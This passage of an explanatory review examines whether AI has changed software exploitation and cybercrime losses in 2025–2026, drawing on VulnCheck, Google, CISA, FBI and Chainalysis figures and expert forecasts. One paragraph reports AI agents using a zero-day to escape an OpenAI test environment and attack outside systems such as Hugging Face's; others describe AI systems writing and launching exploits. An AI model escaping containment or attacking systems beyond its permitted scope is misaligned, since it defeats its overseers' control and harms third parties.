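VulnCheck also tracked 1,061 flaws found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. In November, VulnCheck reported that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

Two exploited flaws is about what one would expect from any 442 new ones. VulnCheck's own figures imply that, within a month of publication, attackers had exploited some 200 of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half of the year. That rate, about 0.6%, would give two or three out of 442. The count of two may still grow, because evidence of an attack often appears months or years later.

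The count is also a poor test of Anthropic's warning, which was about what attackers could do with a model like Mythos Preview. A defender found and reported these 442 flaws. If maintainers fixed them and owners installed the fixes in time, attackers would have had little reason to use them, and the low number would mean that Anthropic's approach had worked.

Disclosing a flaw can also prompt attacks on it. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days. Nothing suggests that any of them knew of the flaw beforehand. Google calls such cases an early indicator and doesn't yet see a trend.

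Google also found that 50% of the flaws it thought AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Researchers tend to point their agents at important software, and that may explain the difference more than AI itself does.

### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

Many published flaws are in programs that hardly anyone uses. Attackers can exploit others only if they already have an account on the machine or if its settings are unusual. An attacker who has a reliable way into a thousand companies gains little from a second way into the same thousand. And some flaws that seem never to have been exploited have surely been used in attacks that went unnoticed.

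In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin puts more weight on attackers' limited time. About 4,000 flaws published in 2025 were rated critical, the highest severity, but CISA added only about 240 to its list of exploited flaws that year. Chauvin attributes most of this 17-fold gap to a shortage of people skilled enough to write exploits, and expects it to close as AI does the work. This is more pressing because open-weight models can write exploits too. Lbath and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, nearly as often as Mythos Preview (14%).

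But attackers already ignore most of the exploits that are freely available. VulnCheck (2026) found exploit code for 10,480 of the flaws catalogued in 2025. Of the 884 flaws it added to its list of exploited flaws that year, about 420 were from 2025. So attackers are known to have used at most 4% of the new flaws that had exploit code. Some of that code was AI-generated and didn't work, so the true share is higher for flaws with usable exploits. Still, a shortage of exploits can't be the main reason most flaws go unused.

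An attacker also has to find victims, get past their other defences and turn the access into money. If AI only made exploits easier to produce, the number of exploited flaws would probably rise by much less than 17 times. CISA added 82 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, well below the pace of 2025, although the count also depends on what CISA decides to list.

AI may make the other steps cheaper too, and this is a better reason to expect change. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The search cost $270 and found three serious flaws, or $90 per flaw, so even software with so few users may be worth attacking. The model couldn't confirm its findings with working exploits, so the experiment tested only the cheapest part of such an attack, but newer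 models can carry out much more of an attack.

### AI in real attacks

In May 2026 Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attackers were criminals who planned to use it widely against a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The exploit bypassed *two-factor authentication*, the second check that many systems make after a password. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google was highly confident that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained an invented severity score, detailed help text and tidy, textbook-style formatting.

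Those signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the program. It also isn't clear that the exploit did any harm. The attackers had made mistakes that probably got in their way, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the planned attack. A more careful criminal would have deleted the invented score, so although this was the first such exploit that anyone recognised, there may have been earlier ones.

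Lbath and colleagues report that in July, AI agents used a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) to escape an environment in which OpenAI was testing them. The agents then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Although no criminal was directing them, the case is clear evidence that agents can use a zero-day outside a laboratory exercise.

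*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November Google had found attackers using an AI system that wrote and launched exploits without human help. The exploits targeted flaws that already had patches. Together with the PaperCut campaign, this leaves no real doubt that AI agents can carry out attacks that used to need skilled people.

It is much harder to tell how common this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a February review by more than 100 experts, found strong evidence that criminals and governments were using AI in cyberattacks but left it uncertain whether this had made attacks more frequent or severe, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*. An investigator may see that an attacker used AI without knowing whether the attack would have happened anyway.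 The cases since then are more serious, but Lbath and colleagues still found nobody in November who could attribute a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents.

### Money lost and services stopped

No reliable count of break-ins exists. Verizon's 2026 study found that exploiting flaws had become the most common way for attackers to break in, but its data end in October 2025. Figures for money lost go back further, but they measure different things. The FBI adds up the losses that people and companies report to it, mostly in the United States. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates what victims worldwide pay to ransomware gangs.

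| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Ransomware payments (Chainalysis) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | About $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | About $0.89 billion |
| 2025 | Nearly $21 billion | About $0.82 billion |

Reported losses rose by about two-thirds in two years, and ransom payments fell by about a third. We can't infer much about patching from either change. Fraud, such as fake investments and emails that trick a company into paying the wrong account, made up 83% of the FBI's total in 2024. AI can help fraudsters write those emails or imitate a voice, but they don't need a software flaw, so the FBI's total could double even if every computer were fully patched.

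Ransom payments are more relevant, but they depend heavily on whether victims agree to pay. Chainalysis reported that payments fell in 2025, even though gangs claimed to have hit about 50% more victims than the year before. Better backups, police action against the gangs and a growing reluctance to pay could all explain the fall. The 2025 figure will probably rise as Chainalysis identifies more of the gangs' accounts. Its first estimate for 2024 was about $814 million.

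Insurance claims are no more consistent. The American insurer Coalition reported that its customers made slightly fewer ransomware claims in 2024 and that the average loss fell by 7%, to $292,000. That year British insurers paid businesses £197 million for cyber claims, more than three times as much as in 2023. Payouts can rise because attacks get worse or because more companies buy insurance. Much of the problem also lies outside software, since hijacked or faked business email and fraudulent transfers accounted for 60% of Coalition's claims.

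A few large incidents can account for most of a year's losses, so losses could differ greatly between two years with the same underlying security. In September 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses such events, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. Earlier in 2025 attackers got into the retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonating someone, and the company expected to lose about £300 million in profit as a result.

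All of these figures are also too early to measure the effect of AI models released in 2026. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, too late to affect losses in 2025. The FBI usually publishes a year's losses the following April, so its figures for 2026 will probably appear in April 2027.

### What the records miss

Investigators can count only the attacks they notice. Charrier and colleagues recorded 14 zero-days in 2025 in *edge devices*, such as firewalls and routers, which connect a network to the internet. They think the real number was higher, because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of that year's zero-days, far less than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues see this as a sign that browser makers' defences are working, but they add that attackers have become better at hiding, which would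 also lower the count.

Better detection raises the count of known zero-days. When attackers use several flaws together, investigators sometimes recover only one of them. In 2025 they recovered the full set more often, so the count grew even where the number of attacks may not have.

Most of the people who count attacks and losses also sell security products or services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) reports on attackers and also advertises Google's own AI defences. VulnCheck is more sceptical, but it sells help in deciding which flaws to patch first, and its customers need that help most when there are many flaws and few of them matter. Both companies' data is still worth considering, but their counts deserve more trust than their headlines.

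Harm can come long after the break-in. By 9 August 2025, criminals were exploiting a flaw in Oracle's business software, weeks before Oracle had a patch. Executives at the affected companies began to receive extortion emails only in late September, so losses measured in August would not have revealed the attack. If attackers quietly broke into many more systems in the autumn of 2026, the damage may not appear in any figures until 2027.

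Finally, nobody can observe 2026 without AI. If exploitation rose by 71%, it might have risen by 30% without AI, or by 150% if only attackers had used it. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing software that defenders had searched thoroughly using AI with similar software that they hadn't. But AI companies gave their strongest models first to the makers of the most important programs, which attackers also prefer to target, so the two groups would differ from the start. The catalogue doesn't help much either, because fewer than 3% of its new entries in 2026 list an AI system as the finder, and the real share must be higher.

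Lbath and colleagues see two explanations for the data. Defenders may have coped with many more serious flaws without falling further behind, which would be a real achievement. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or not in ways that the catalogues record, in which case the data don't yet test whether defenders can keep up with AI-assisted attacks. PaperCut and Google's November findings suggest that this test has begun, at least for known flaws.

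### Who the experts think is ahead

Most published judgements rely on what AI can do rather than on what attackers have done with it. Lohn's 2025 review covers the many ways AI could affect attack and defence but doesn't conclude which side will benefit more. CNAS feared in the same year that new AI abilities could favour attackers. Both were published before the 2026 attack data was available.

Bruce Schneier and his co-authors were more dramatic in October 2025. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) opens by saying that AI agents are already hacking computers, and predicts that "this is going to change everything". Two of its first examples are weaker than they sound. The essay credits the company XBOW with more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, but Lbath and colleagues found that the recipients had closed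 886 of XBOW's reports by June 2025 and judged 72% of those genuine. The essay also calls the 54 flaws from DARPA's contest new, although the organisers had planted them. In both examples, the AI was working for defenders. The attacks of 2026 nevertheless support the prediction better than these examples do.

Schneier later took a deliberately optimistic view in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. He imagines AI that routinely finds and patches flaws, but stresses how many unknowns this depends on. The essay describes what defenders might achieve, so it is compatible with the earlier one about what attackers can already do.

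Several authors, including Google's deSouza, expect a difficult period followed by an advantage for defenders. Chauvin expects the difficult period to be 2026 and 2027. This forecast rests on an estimate, which Chauvin calls a best guess, that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs Mythos Preview searched. If they found 75 out of 100, only 25 remain, so no later model can find as many. The smaller number of serious flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox fits this estimate. But by October, Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that old, severe flaws were running out. They found that people were reporting severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

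Even Chauvin is optimistic only about software flaws. AI agents that break into live networks could remain a problem for much longer, and Chauvin thinks they might raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people at least tenfold. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on a similar group, organisations that are slow to adopt new defences.

VulnCheck, by contrast, concluded in July that the effect of AI so far had been "real but modest" and that giving defenders the best models would likely help them more than attackers. That was a fair reading of data that ended in June, but "modest" is harder to defend after Google's figures for the summer and the PaperCut attack a month after VulnCheck's report.

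The next year of counts should help decide between these views. If Chauvin is right, attackers should exploit more n-days while owners struggle to install the fixes, but fewer zero-days as defenders find the old flaws first. In 2026 n-days rose as expected, but zero-days rose too, and August had twice as many zero-days as the year's average month.
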